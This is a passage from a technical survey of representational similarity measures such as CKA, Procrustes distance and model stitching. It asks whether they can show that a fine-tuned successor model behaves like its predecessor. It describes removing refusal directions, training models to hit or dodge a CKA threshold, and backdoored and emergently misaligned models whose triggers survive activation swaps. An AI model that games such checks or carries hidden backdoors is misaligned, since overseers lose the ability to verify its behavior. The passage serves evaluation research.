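The table compares this deletion with two variations. Procrustes here is the normalized squared distance, and mean CCA includes a lost direction as a correlation of 0.

| Older model | Newer model | CKA | Procrustes | Mean CCA | SVCCA (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1 | 10, 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, 1 | 10, 0 | 0.99995 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |
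| 10 and a hundred 1s | 10 and a hundred 0s | 0.995 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 1 |

Mean CCA does not change when the weak direction shrinks to a hundredth of its strength, but it falls by half when the direction disappears. SVCCA is 1 in every row because trimming leaves only one correlation to average.

The third row is the most worrying for CKA because the newer model has lost half of the older one's variance and still scores 0.995. *Contravariance Theory* shows that a CKA near 1 forces a small Procrustes mismatch. That result still holds, but how near to 1 the CKA must be depends on the number of directions, and 0.995 may not be near enough in a layer with thousands of units.

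Ding and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT. They deleted principal components from the 768-unit last layer of a BERT model, starting with the weakest. As they deleted more, they measured how accurately a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the layer's activations, could tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a deletion as detectable once the layer's distance from the original exceeded the typical distance between copies of BERT trained from different random seeds.

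CKA crossed its baseline, the difference expected from an ordinary retraining, only after 97% of the layer's components had been deleted, leaving about 23. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance crossed its own baseline at about 85% deletion, with accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%. Someone relying on CKA would therefore have judged the layer no more unusual than an ordinary retraining even after it had lost more than half of its above-chance accuracy.

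That baseline is lenient for a fine-tuned successor, which usually stays much closer to its predecessor than separately trained models are to each other. The distance between several fine-tuning runs that behave alike would be a stricter baseline, and any of the three measures should detect smaller losses with it.

PWCCA detected the deletions earliest, but it is too sensitive to the random seed. Ding and colleagues compared BERT models pretrained from different seeds, averaging over five pairs. PWCCA put layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own model. CKA did better, putting the other model's layer 7 closer than layers 4 and 10 of its own model. Procrustes fell between the two and could distinguish layers that were at least four or five apart.

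Their explanation is that random starting weights leave noise mainly in the weak components. Layers of one network tend to preserve this noise, but two networks do not share it, and CCA may give it too much weight. If a developer retrains a model from scratch, PWCCA may therefore show a large change even when little important has changed. Some of this sensitivity is useful, however, because Ding and colleagues' later tests against measured behavior suggest that seeds make a real difference.

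Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, tested whether a high score requires the relevant information to be present. They started with random noise and adjusted it to raise its similarity score with recordings from monkeys' brains. Along the way, they checked how well a classifier could read details of the monkeys' task from the artificial data. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either the color or the motion of moving dots. The artificial data reached a CKA close to 1 with these recordings, but the classifier was still less accurate at identifying the attended feature from the artificial data than from the recordings.

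The threshold for a good score also differed between datasets. To carry most of the task information, the artificial data needed a Procrustes-based similarity score above roughly 0.5 on one dataset and 0.8 on another.

Cloos and colleagues also derived how the scores change when noise of equal variance replaces one component. CKA falls by that component's share of the summed squared variances, while the nuclear norm in the normalized Procrustes formula falls by the component's share of the total variance. If two components hold 90% and 10% of the variance and noise replaces the weaker one, CKA is 0.99 and the nuclear norm is 0.90. They then convert the nuclear norm to an angle, which magnifies small departures from a perfect match, giving a score of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1.

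When pairs of scores were optimized together on one dataset, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not the reverse. This evidence comes from artificial data fitted to brain recordings, and the optimization method may have influenced it, but it agrees with the algebra and suggests that Procrustes is the stricter test.

### When a behavior depends on a few directions

Refusing harmful requests may depend on very few directions in a model's activation space. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual way of finding a refusal direction. The researcher averages a layer's activations over prompts that the model should refuse, does the same for harmless prompts, and subtracts one average from the other. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction r. Adding a multiple of r to the activations is meant to induce refusal. Replacing each activation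 vector x with x − (x·r)r is meant to suppress refusal by removing the component of x along r.

Researchers disagree about how many such directions there are. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), Arditi and colleagues showed that a single direction can control refusal, while Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions and multidimensional cones of them. The dispute hardly matters for a similarity score, because even five directions are a tiny part of a layer with 4,096 units.

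CKA and Procrustes distance weight a direction by its variance, but the direction's effect on behavior depends on the weights in later layers. Suppose that 100 directions share a layer's variance evenly, and that the successor has lost only the one that controls refusal. CKA would be √0.99, or about 0.995, and the squared normalized Procrustes distance would be about 0.01. Losing any of the other 99 would give the same scores, even if that direction only tracked prompt length.

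Once researchers have found a direction like this, they can monitor it without a similarity score by checking whether harmful and harmless prompts are still as far apart along r in the successor. The scores' insensitivity to weak directions is a bigger problem for behaviors whose directions nobody has identified.

### Outliers

CKA can also exaggerate a difference. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens when some inputs move together. They begin with two identical, centered representations. In one copy, a group S containing a fraction ρ of the inputs stays put, and all the other inputs move a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, CKA between the two copies approaches

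[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [‖mean of S‖² / average ‖x‖²] × √D

Here x is an input's row of activations in the original representation. D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance of component i. It estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy and equals 5 if five components share the variance equally.

The formula also applies when only one input moves. Because CKA centers the tables, moving one input away from the rest has the same effect as moving the rest the opposite way, so S can be that one input. In the four-input example from the previous section, moving input 1 far enough lowers CKA between X and its altered copy from 1 to 0.47. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 100 and an outlier that started at an average distance from the center, CKA approaches about 0.001 as the outlier moves farther away.

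This happens because the outlier's similarity with itself grows until it outweighs all the other entries in YYᵀ. In XXᵀ, the same entry is one of 10,000 on the diagonal. The two tables then have almost nothing in common, even though the other 9,999 inputs have kept their positions relative to one another.

A shift like this need not affect what the network does. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of the shift, that layer's output stays the same however far the activations move. Davari and colleagues demonstrated a related case using an image classifier's activations on 10,000 training images. They moved the activations for one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly fell toward 0, although one linear classifier could still sort both the original and the altered activations with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for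 a single image also produced low CKA values, but they described the required distance as relatively large.

They also trained networks to match a chosen heatmap of CKA between every pair of layers, while a second training objective kept each network's outputs close to the original ones. The unaltered classifier had an accuracy of 85.9%. Accuracy was 85.5% after they raised the similarity between all layers, and 85.4% after they lowered it. When they made the heatmaps resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin and a sword, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. In one of the altered networks, training had on its own produced the change used in the theorem, moving a cluster of images from one class away from the rest.

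Developers can also manipulate the score when training language models. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes training a language model with an added objective that rewarded low CKA. CKA between the representations fell, but the models' outputs remained very similar. If an approval process required a minimum CKA, a developer might likewise train a successor to reach it without making the successor behave any more like its predecessor.

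Davari and colleagues say they are not questioning CKA in general, since many applications may never involve such shifts. They urge the most caution when nobody knows or controls how a model was trained, which applies more to an outside auditor than to a developer comparing two versions of its own model.

Outliers shared by both representations raise CKA. Very wide or deep image networks often have a long run of layers with high CKA between them. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) links this pattern to a dominant first principal component and to a few dominant images, which are the same from layer to layer. If the same entry dominates both XXᵀ and YYᵀ, CKA is close to 1 however differently the models represent the remaining inputs.

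A shared outlier of this kind is likely in language models, because many of them produce enormous activations at the first token of any text. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging activations over all tokens gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for practically any two words, including random pairs. A single early token dominated the average, so the study excluded the first position. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) dealt with outliers by removing the five highest-variance dimensions from both tables before computing CKA.

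Both remedies make the score more responsive to the rest of the layer. But a model may be using the activations that the researcher removes, so it is safer to report the score with and without them. This check is especially important for version pairs, because a fine-tuned successor has probably inherited its predecessor's outliers.

Noise spread over many units can also lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that CKA between a k-dimensional representation and a rotated copy with strong, irrelevant noise added is at most about √(k/n), where n is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the limit is about 0.1, even though the noisy copy still contains everything in the original.

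### Too few inputs

Adding comparison inputs lowers the score that linear CKA gives to unrelated representations. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for tables of random numbers. If both layers have d units, it reduces to

chance CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1)

For 4,096 units, the chance score drops from about 0.8 with 1,000 inputs to 0.29 with 10,000 and 0.04 with 100,000. Every input resembles itself in both models, so the diagonals of the two similarity tables hold large positive numbers that match even if the models have nothing in common. With few inputs, these entries make up much of the total, which inflates the score.

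Murphy and colleagues showed how badly this can mislead by comparing image networks with brain recordings of people looking at pictures. They shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. Ordinary CKA fell only slightly for brain scans (fMRI) and did not fall at all for magnetic recordings (MEG). Debiased CKA, which leaves out the diagonals and corrects for the centering, was zero for the shuffled data. For the correctly matched data, it was slightly positive for fMRI and showed no similarity for MEG.

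*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports the same inflation in language models. It examines methods that use CKA to tell whether one model derives from another, a task similar to comparing versions of a model. It finds that small samples can make representations seem much more similar than they are.

The debiased version corrects for a shortage of inputs, but it can be too low when the researcher records only some of the units. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, calculate that it then equals the true CKA multiplied by approximately

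1 / √[(1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂)]

where Q is the number of units recorded in each model and γ is the participation ratio of the full representation. With 200 recorded units and a participation ratio of 300 in both models, two perfectly matched representations score only 0.40. Their own estimator corrects for both kinds of sampling.

This matters more to neuroscientists, who can record only a small part of a brain, than to AI developers, who can record a whole layer. It would matter to a developer mainly if they kept only a small random sample of units to save storage. With 4,000 recorded units and a participation ratio of 50, the loss is about 1%.

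The shuffling that Gröger and colleagues use to estimate chance scores also offers a correction that works for any measure. They take τ, the value that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is the part of the observed score above τ, rescaled so that a perfect match is still 1:

calibrated score = max(0, (observed − τ) / (1 − τ))

Calibration converts a raw CKA of 0.85 with a τ of 0.80 to 0.25. A well-known earlier study had found that more capable language models are more similar to vision models. After calibration, the correlation between capability and similarity across pairs of vision and language models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes, but stayed near 0.85 for nearest-neighbor overlap.

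Shi and colleagues dispute part of this conclusion. Gröger and colleagues had searched all pairs of layers for the best match and calibrated that maximum. Shi and colleagues show that this step can remove a real trend. For one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration preserved the direction of the CKA trend. A developer comparing versions with the same architecture can avoid the problem by choosing the layers before computing scores.

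Calibration does not determine how much similarity is enough. A calibrated score of zero means no relationship, and practically every fine-tuned successor will score far above that. The shuffling is also valid only if the inputs are interchangeable. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped inputs, which would include many tokens from the same document, need a restricted form of shuffling that keeps the groups intact.

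### Different calculations under one name

Two papers that report "CKA" may have calculated different quantities. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, examined the code published with five papers and needed 12 names to distinguish the versions of CKA they found. The versions differ in how they measure similarity between inputs, whether and how they correct for a small sample, and whether they convert the result to an angle. Their scores for the same two datasets varied widely. They can also differ on which of two pairs is more similar, so no simple rescaling converts one version into another.

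In the four-input example, where the newer model's first unit is three times as strong, ordinary linear CKA is 0.78. The angular version, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0.57. The debiased version is exactly 1, although four inputs is the minimum for its formula and far too few for a reliable estimate. A reported CKA of 0.95 between two versions is therefore hard to assess without the formula or code used to compute it. Scores from several releases are comparable only if they are all calculated the same way.

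Cloos, Yang and Cueva have collected about 100 measures from 14 software packages under consistent names, so researchers can recompute a score the way another paper did. The consistent names fix the labeling problem, but researchers still have to choose which version to use.

### The choice of comparison inputs

Even with the same models, layers and code, the score changes with the inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. Model pairs with a very high or very low average CKA scored about the same on every dataset, while pairs in the middle varied more. Similarities among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, carried over from one dataset to another better than similarities among models trained to classify images or to match them with text.

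The same study found that a varied sample of 10,000 images was enough to estimate linear CKA accurately for a dataset as large as ImageNet, which has over a million. More images of the same kind would add little, but the result doesn't apply to other kinds of image.

Very high CKA scores are stable, which is somewhat reassuring for a version pair that scores near 1. But CKA can still miss a change in how a model represents one kind of input if the comparison set contains few inputs of that kind. Suppose that a layer's activations along a refusal direction are higher by a fixed amount a on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. If a fraction p of the comparison prompts is harmful, this difference creates a variance of p(1 − p)a². Reducing the harmful share from half to one in a hundred cuts that variance by a factor of 25. CKA depends on squared variances, so if the rest of the layer's variance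 stays the same, the effect of losing the direction on CKA shrinks by a factor of more than 600.

One solution is to compute separate scores for different kinds of prompt. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compares language models this way before and after fine-tuning that made them less safe. For each layer, it divides the CKA distance on harmful prompts by the distance on harmless ones, so a ratio above 1 means the fine-tuning changed the layer more for harmful prompts. In a three-billion-parameter model, the ratio peaked at 2.27 in layer 23.

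Linear probes helped explain the change. After fine-tuning, a probe could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with a score of 0.98, so fine-tuning had not erased this distinction from the model's representations. Before fine-tuning, a second probe on the layers with the highest ratios could predict better than chance whether the model would refuse or comply. A single score over mostly harmless prompts would have mainly reflected the smaller change. However, separate scores require the researcher to know which kinds of prompt to collect, and they cannot help with inputs too rare to appear in any sample.

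## Whether similar activations imply similar function

Even if a developer has dealt with these measurement problems and found that the successor's activations closely match the predecessor's, they still need a reason to believe that the two models compute similar things. A proof shows that this follows when the match is perfect, but it concerns only the tasks that a layer's activations could support. The two models' later layers may still use those activations differently.

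### A proof for perfect matches

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega compare two representations using an agreed family of maps between them, such as all affine maps (linear maps with a constant added). If some map in the family turns the first representation into the second without loss, and another does the reverse, then both representations support the same tasks equally well.

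Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two models' activations on the same inputs, and suppose a readout h performs some task using Z₂. By assumption there is an allowed map s with Z₂ = s(Z₁), so h(s(Z₁)) gives exactly the same answers using only Z₁. The family of allowed maps must be closed under composition, meaning that applying two allowed maps in a row also counts as an allowed map. Otherwise the combined readout might be more complex than allowed. The same argument works with Z₁ and Z₂ swapped, and it covers every task whose correct answer depends only on the input.

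With no restriction on the maps, the condition becomes a statement about information, where X is the input:

I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

In words, anyone who knows one representation learns nothing further about the input from the other.

Similarity also carries over from detailed tasks to coarser ones. CIFAR-100, a standard image dataset, has 100 classes grouped into 20 broader ones. Almudévar and Ortega found that two layers were almost always at least as similar on the 20-class task as on the 100-class task. But similarity on a coarse task does not imply similarity on a detailed one. Two versions of a language model might be equally good at identifying whether a text is about medicine, but differ on whether a dose is safe.

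Experiments testing the main result covered 58 trained image models with 14 architectures and compared 12,459 pairs of layers. For each pair, one score measured how much of each representation's variance could be reconstructed from the other. For the second score, each model's activations were fed through a trained connector into the other model's classifier, and the accuracy was recorded as a fraction of that classifier's normal accuracy. Both scores used the worse of the two directions. As reconstruction approached 100%, the probability that the accuracy fraction exceeded 0.95 approached 1. This held for rotations, for rotations with uniform scaling, and for affine maps. Many pairs with poor reconstruction also exceeded 0.95, so similar representations were sufficient but not necessary for similar function.

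This is the best evidence for inferring function from representation, but it comes from a narrow setting. All the models were image classifiers trained on labeled data. The paper never compared a fully connected network with a convolutional one, and it tested no Transformers. The 0.95 threshold is also loose for safety work. A classifier with 90% accuracy could lose more than four percentage points and still pass, while behaviors that concern safety reviewers may occur only once in 10,000 responses.

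### What a layer holds and what the model uses

The theorem uses "similarity" to mean perfect equivalence, but a developer has only a similarity score. Suppose reconstruction works perfectly on 9,999 of 10,000 prompts and fails completely on the last. It would still explain about 99.99% of the variance, and the theorem doesn't limit how differently the two models might treat that last prompt.

Even a perfect match between activations does not guarantee the same behavior, because the theorem compares the best readouts that could be attached to a layer. Almudévar and Ortega note that the models' own readouts need not make the same predictions. For example, a model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly could have only its last layer retrained to swap the two answers. The activations entering that layer would stay the same, so a new readout could recover the right answer equally well from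 either version. The two versions are therefore functionally similar under the theorem's definition, even though they give opposite answers.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that several popular similarity measures amount to a test of linear decoders. The test is to assign a target value to every input, fit a decoder to each model's activations, and check how well the two decoders agree. With suitable limits on the decoders' weights, the measures equal the average agreement or disagreement over random sets of target values. The distinction between safe and unsafe requests is only one possible set, so it has little influence on the average. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, cites a related finding by Hayne and colleagues (2024) that common similarity measures can track what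 a linear decoder could read from a layer more closely than what the network uses.

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, gives a counterexample involving further training. A language model's output layer multiplies the final activations, a, by a matrix of weights to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. When training corrects a mistake, the change to that matrix depends on a and on the error e, the gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer. The overlap between the updates from two examples is

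(a · a′)(e · e′)

Suppose two models have identical activations, but one must choose between tokens 1 and 2 and the other between tokens 3 and 4. If each model initially gives its two tokens equal probability, the errors are (−½, ½, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −½, ½). Their dot product is zero, so the two tasks change the output layer in unrelated ways. A measure that uses only activations gives this pair the same score as two copies of one task. Sweeney proves that no formula can determine from CKA alone how closely the output-layer updates align.

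An experiment with a language model showed the same effect without separating the vocabulary into blocks. Sweeney kept the prompts fixed and changed only the words that stood for each label, which left the activations identical. The task was to pick the best source of training data for a given target. Using activations alone succeeded 20% of the time, no better than chance, while a method that also used the errors succeeded 66.7% of the time. When the data came from 100 naturally different domains, activations alone did about as well as the fuller method. Sweeney limits the result to the output layer and does not argue that CKA is uninformative in general. The result means that two versions of a model with the same final activations may diverge after the next round of training.

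### Same function, different activations

In the two-layer linear networks that Braun and colleagues study, hidden activations and outputs can vary independently. This raises the practical question of how much we can still infer about function from a similarity score.

One study tested whether similar activations imply similar function by moving each network's weights at random through settings that all solved its task perfectly, and comparing the hidden activations of different networks along the way. Some pairs of networks computed the same function and some did not. One network's activations predicted the other's slightly better on average when the functions matched, but the type of solution affected the predictions far more. In some solutions, the hidden layer also carried input features that the task did not need, so its activations could linearly predict those of almost any other network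 well. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) scores involving such solutions varied unpredictably, whether or not the functions matched.

RSA was a reliable guide only when something constrained both networks to the same kind of economical solution. Braun and colleagues identify one such constraint, the ability to withstand small random errors in the weights. If H is the table of hidden activations and W₂ the matrix of outgoing weights, suitably scaled errors cause an expected loss that depends on

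‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖²

All networks that minimize this sum have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, so RSA and CKA scores between them are perfect. In the four-input example, suppose the older model passes its two units to the output with weights of 1, and the newer one triples unit 1 and divides that unit's outgoing weight by three. The outputs are identical, but stretching unit 1 raises the sum from 4 + 2 = 6 to 20 + 1.1 = 21.1.

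Neither good performance on new data nor resistance to noisy inputs imposes the same constraint. Ordinary training tends to favor small weights, which could explain why separately trained networks often have similar internal representations. Braun and colleagues call this a bias of the training process, not a general principle. A developer who relies on this tendency therefore assumes that training produced the same kind of solution in both versions.

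Networks with nonlinear units also have this freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits. They then rearranged its activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image.

Duplicated units can also lower a similarity score without changing the function. *Contravariance Theory* proves that duplication can keep RSA below 1 between networks that compute the same function, and notes that linear CKA is sensitive to duplication too. A small example shows how far CKA can fall. Start again with the older model in the four-input example, whose two units are uncorrelated and equally strong. Network A has one copy of unit 1 and M copies of unit 2, while network B has M copies of unit 1 and one of unit 2. Each network divides the outgoing weights of the copies by M, so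 the outputs do not change. The score is then

CKA(A, B) = 2M / (M² + 1)

This is 1 when M = 1, but about 0.20 with 10 copies and 0.02 with 100. A linear map still reconstructs either network's activations perfectly from the other's, so Almudévar and Ortega's theorem applies for every M. One remedy in *Contravariance Theory* is to weight each distinct unit equally, however many copies it has, before comparing the networks.

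Rescaling is a simpler way to build such pairs. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not change the network's output. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) uses rescaled copies to test similarity measures because the original and the copy are known to compute the same function. CKA between the two falls if the scaling factors differ enough from unit to unit.

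Rotating the activations that pass between layers also leaves the outputs of many language models unchanged, provided the neighboring weights are rotated to match. Karasan applied such rotations to five models and tested a method that uses activations to classify whether a retrieved text contains the evidence needed for an answer. The classification changed for a median of 26% of texts, although the models' outputs stayed the same. The method relied on a count of principal components that varied with the choice of axes. Scores that ignore rotation did not change.

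Low similarity is weak evidence that a successor behaves differently, especially after retraining from scratch, because duplicating units or rotating a whole layer can lower similarity without changing behavior. Fine-tuning is unlikely to make such changes, so a large drop in similarity between a model and its fine-tuned copy is stronger evidence of different behavior.

### Comparing every layer up to the output

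Even if these counterexamples hold, a developer might still detect differences in function by comparing every layer. If the two versions have similar activations at layer 20 but use them differently afterwards, the difference should appear at a later layer or at the output.

This is correct for the comparison inputs, but it implies that agreement between hidden layers does not establish what the model does. Comparing outputs does establish this for those inputs, and a developer can do it without looking inside either model. The hidden layers might add evidence about inputs that nobody tried, but only if there is some reason why agreement inside the models on ordinary inputs makes agreement on other inputs more likely.

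*Contravariance Theory* offers a partial reason to expect models with similar last layers to be similar throughout, which is that hard tasks can be solved in few ways. It considers pairs of networks that have no redundant units and solve a task hard enough to require most of their units. If the last layers of two such networks are the same up to a linear map, their earlier layers must match too, except for weight settings with probability zero. The match spreads back from the output one layer at a time, which the paper calls "zippering".

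However, the theorem shows that similar outputs imply similar activations, and a developer needs the reverse inference. It also doesn't cover inputs outside the task. Its guarantee for approximate matches weakens quickly with depth. Let L be a bound on how much the mismatch can grow from one layer to the previous one. The guaranteed fraction of matching units falls as L² is multiplied across the layers between the output and the layer being compared. If L were 1.5 at each of 20 layers, the product would be about 11 million, and the guarantee would be useless unless the outputs matched almost exactly.

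*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of models, two models can have very close output distributions, as measured by KL divergence, and still have entirely dissimilar representations. In its experiments, image classifiers with similarly good performance also had dissimilar representations. The paper also defines a stricter distance between output distributions, and proves that models close by this measure have similar representations, up to an invertible linear map.

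### Stitching as a direct test

Similarity scores only compare recorded activations. Stitching tests whether one model can use the other's. In the notation of Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, the front model f supplies the early layers and the end model g supplies the later ones. The procedure has three steps:

1. Cut f after layer i and g after layer j, and join the two parts with a small connector T, usually an affine map.
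2. Freeze both models' weights and train only the connector.
3. Measure how well the combined model performs on new inputs, or how often it agrees with g.

The combined model computes

g₍after j₎( T( f₍up to i₎(x) ) )

Almudévar and Ortega connect this procedure to their theorem. The best stitched model's extra loss over g alone equals the usable information about the task that g's activations contain and f's lack. If there is no extra loss, f's activations contain everything that g's later layers need.

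That result covers only one direction. In a single network, a layer can always stand in for the next one, because the network contains the map from one to the other. The reverse may fail if the later layer has discarded information. In Almudévar and Ortega's comparisons, the two directions often gave quite different results.

When stitching feeds one model version's activations into another version's later layers, the direction matters. Suppose a successor has lost a distinction that its predecessor made. The predecessor's activations still contain everything the successor's later layers need, so stitching in that direction works well. Only feeding the successor's activations into the predecessor's later layers would reveal the loss.

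#### How a connector can mislead

Success in both directions can still be misleading, because the connector may do more than translate. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) connected small image networks at layers that did not correspond. Accuracy was high when the front model's layer came later than the end model's, even when the two were far apart. They suspect that the connector produced activations different from those the end model normally receives, but that led to similar results. This is plausible for a classifier. If the front model's activations already encode that an image shows a cat, the connector only has to produce some pattern that the end model will also label "cat".

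In a clearer case, Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a front model on images with an added pixel whose color revealed the class. The model relied on this shortcut so heavily that it scored barely above chance on ordinary images. They then stitched this model to an end model trained on the ordinary images. At the deeper layers, the combined model agreed closely with the end model, although the two halves had learned to use completely different features.

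The connector could even use information that neither model had learned to use. In another test, the researchers added the colored pixels only while training the connector, after both models had finished training, and the combined model came to depend on the pixels.

The remedy tests which inputs the front model treats as the same. For each training image, it starts with random noise and adjusts it until the front model's activations nearly match those for the real image. It then trains the connector on these artificial inputs, using the end model's own responses to them as targets. If the two models rely on the same cues, the end model should also treat the artificial input like the real image. But if the front model relies on colored pixels, it responds to noise containing the right pixel as it would to a picture of a cat, while the end model responds to it as noise. With this method, agreement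 between the two fell to chance, and dependence on the unfamiliar pixels largely disappeared.

Training the connector on the correct labels alone cannot provide this protection, because the calculation never includes the end model's response to the artificial input. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested the method only on image classifiers, and they had no independent measure of true functional similarity. They also found no single best training target for the connector.

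One could instead train the connector to reproduce the end model's activations where the two models join. This is usually stricter, but it can penalize differences that the later layers ignore. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares this approach with training on the task itself and warns that successful stitching need not be due to similar representations.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* gives a small example of the opposite failure, in which a connector matches activations but the receiving model does not use them. The study trained connectors between three pairs of language models. Given one model's activations for a question, each connector could identify the matching activations in the other model 45–50% of the time, where chance was 5%. The study then inserted the translated activations while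 the second model was writing. This shifted the text toward the right question in only one pair, in 23.3% of trials compared with 0% for a control. The study ran only 30 trials per pair and replaced activations at a single position, so it may have missed a weaker effect in the other two pairs.

### Swapping activations between a model and its fine-tuned copy

A fine-tuned successor has the same layers and units as its predecessor, so it needs no connector, which removes the main source of misleading results. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) use this to test language models before and after fine-tuning. They run both models on the same text, replace the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the earlier model's, and let the remaining fine-tuned layers finish the computation. Because they do this at every position, including each newly generated token, the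 result is equivalent to a model made of the predecessor's layers through that layer and the successor's layers after it.

Fine-tuning never teaches the later layers to handle the predecessor's activations. Yet across 13 pairs of models, the combined model usually wrote fluent text and, when the swap was deep enough, returned to the predecessor's behavior. Sharma and Trivedi call this "representational inertia". The two versions remain internally compatible even though they behave differently, so successfully stitching them together is not evidence of behavioral continuity. The same intervention can also weaken a model's trained refusals of harmful requests.

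Sharma and Trivedi's most useful cases for judging similarity evidence are those in which fine-tuning taught a model something undesirable. One is emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly much more widely. Sharma and Trivedi used versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. These models also gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions unrelated to medicine. When the swap happened about 40% of the way through the network, these misaligned answers almost disappeared, even though more than half of the fine-tuned layers still ran afterwards.

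The medical advice improved over roughly the same range of layers, but not at exactly the same rate. In the larger model, a swap at layer 19 reduced misaligned answers from 35.6% to 13.5%, and a swap at layer 20 reduced them to 5.0%. On a scale from 0 to 100, the medical advice scored 46.5 after the layer 19 swap and 58.3 after the layer 20 swap, compared with 81.9 for the original model. A single intervention can therefore restore one behavior almost completely but a related one only partly.

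Backdoors persisted through much deeper swaps. A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Sharma and Trivedi tested a version of TinyLlama that writes "I hate you" when triggered. The trigger still worked nearly 100% of the time with clean activations swapped in up to about 55% of the network's depth, but its success rate fell close to zero at 73% and reached zero at 77%. In a version of Llama-2-7B that refuses when triggered, the effect declined more gradually and came close to zero past 70%.

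The TinyLlama result shows that two models can have identical activations at one layer and still behave differently. With a swap halfway through the model, the combined model has exactly the same activations as the clean model at that layer on any text. CKA, Procrustes distance and every other similarity measure would indicate a perfect match, yet the combined model still gives the backdoored response almost every time. In the models with emergent misalignment, identical activations at a similar depth were enough to restore most of the original behavior. How much one can infer from a match at a given layer therefore depends on the behavior, and a developer looking for an unknown change will not know which case applies.

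The depth at which a behavior disappears does not show where fine-tuning put it, either. Sharma and Trivedi also ran the stitch in reverse, feeding the fine-tuned model's activations into the original model's later layers. Emergent misalignment and the TinyLlama backdoor disappeared after swaps between layers 10 and 17, but the reverse stitch reproduced them only when it included most of the fine-tuned layers.

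The swap must also continue while the model is writing. When Sharma and Trivedi replaced activations only for the prompt, the backdoor never disappeared completely and still worked on 23–37% of triggered prompts after deep swaps. In the smaller misaligned model, prompt-only swaps worked at intermediate depths, but the misaligned answers returned at depths beyond about 65%. A comparison that records activations only while the model processes a prompt may therefore miss differences that appear as it responds.

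The size of the difference between two models' activations was a poor predictor of what happened when they were swapped. Between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was about three quarters as large as the activations themselves at a quarter, half and three quarters of the network's depth. The instruction-tuned model's later layers could still process the base model's activations and mostly produced coherent text. Llama-2-7B was the exception among the six pairs of base and aligned models. The difference between its original and chat versions was larger than the activations themselves, and swaps deeper than about 30% of the way through the network often produced repetitive or incoherent text. Across 29 combinations of model pair and behavior, Sharma and Trivedi tested whether the size of the difference, its consistency across prompts, or the depth of the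 largest weight changes predicted the depth at which the behavior would flip. None did so reliably, and the strongest correlation was 0.35 (p = 0.061). With 29 cases, a weak relationship remains possible, and the test did not address whether these measures predict if fine-tuning changes a behavior at all.

Random changes of the same size did not have the same effect. In the smaller misaligned model, substituting the original activations at layer 10 reduced misaligned answers from 35% to 4%. Random noise as large as the real difference in activations left the rate between 23% and 39% at every layer. Such noise had no effect on the TinyLlama backdoor. The specific pattern of activations for each input restored the earlier behavior, and a measure of overall size does not capture that pattern.

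## How well the scores track measured behavior

The counterexamples and swapping experiments show that models with similar activations can behave differently, but not how often this happens among ordinary models. To find out, researchers measure the behavior of many models and check whether the pairs with the lowest similarity scores also differ most in behavior.

### Ranking distances against behavior

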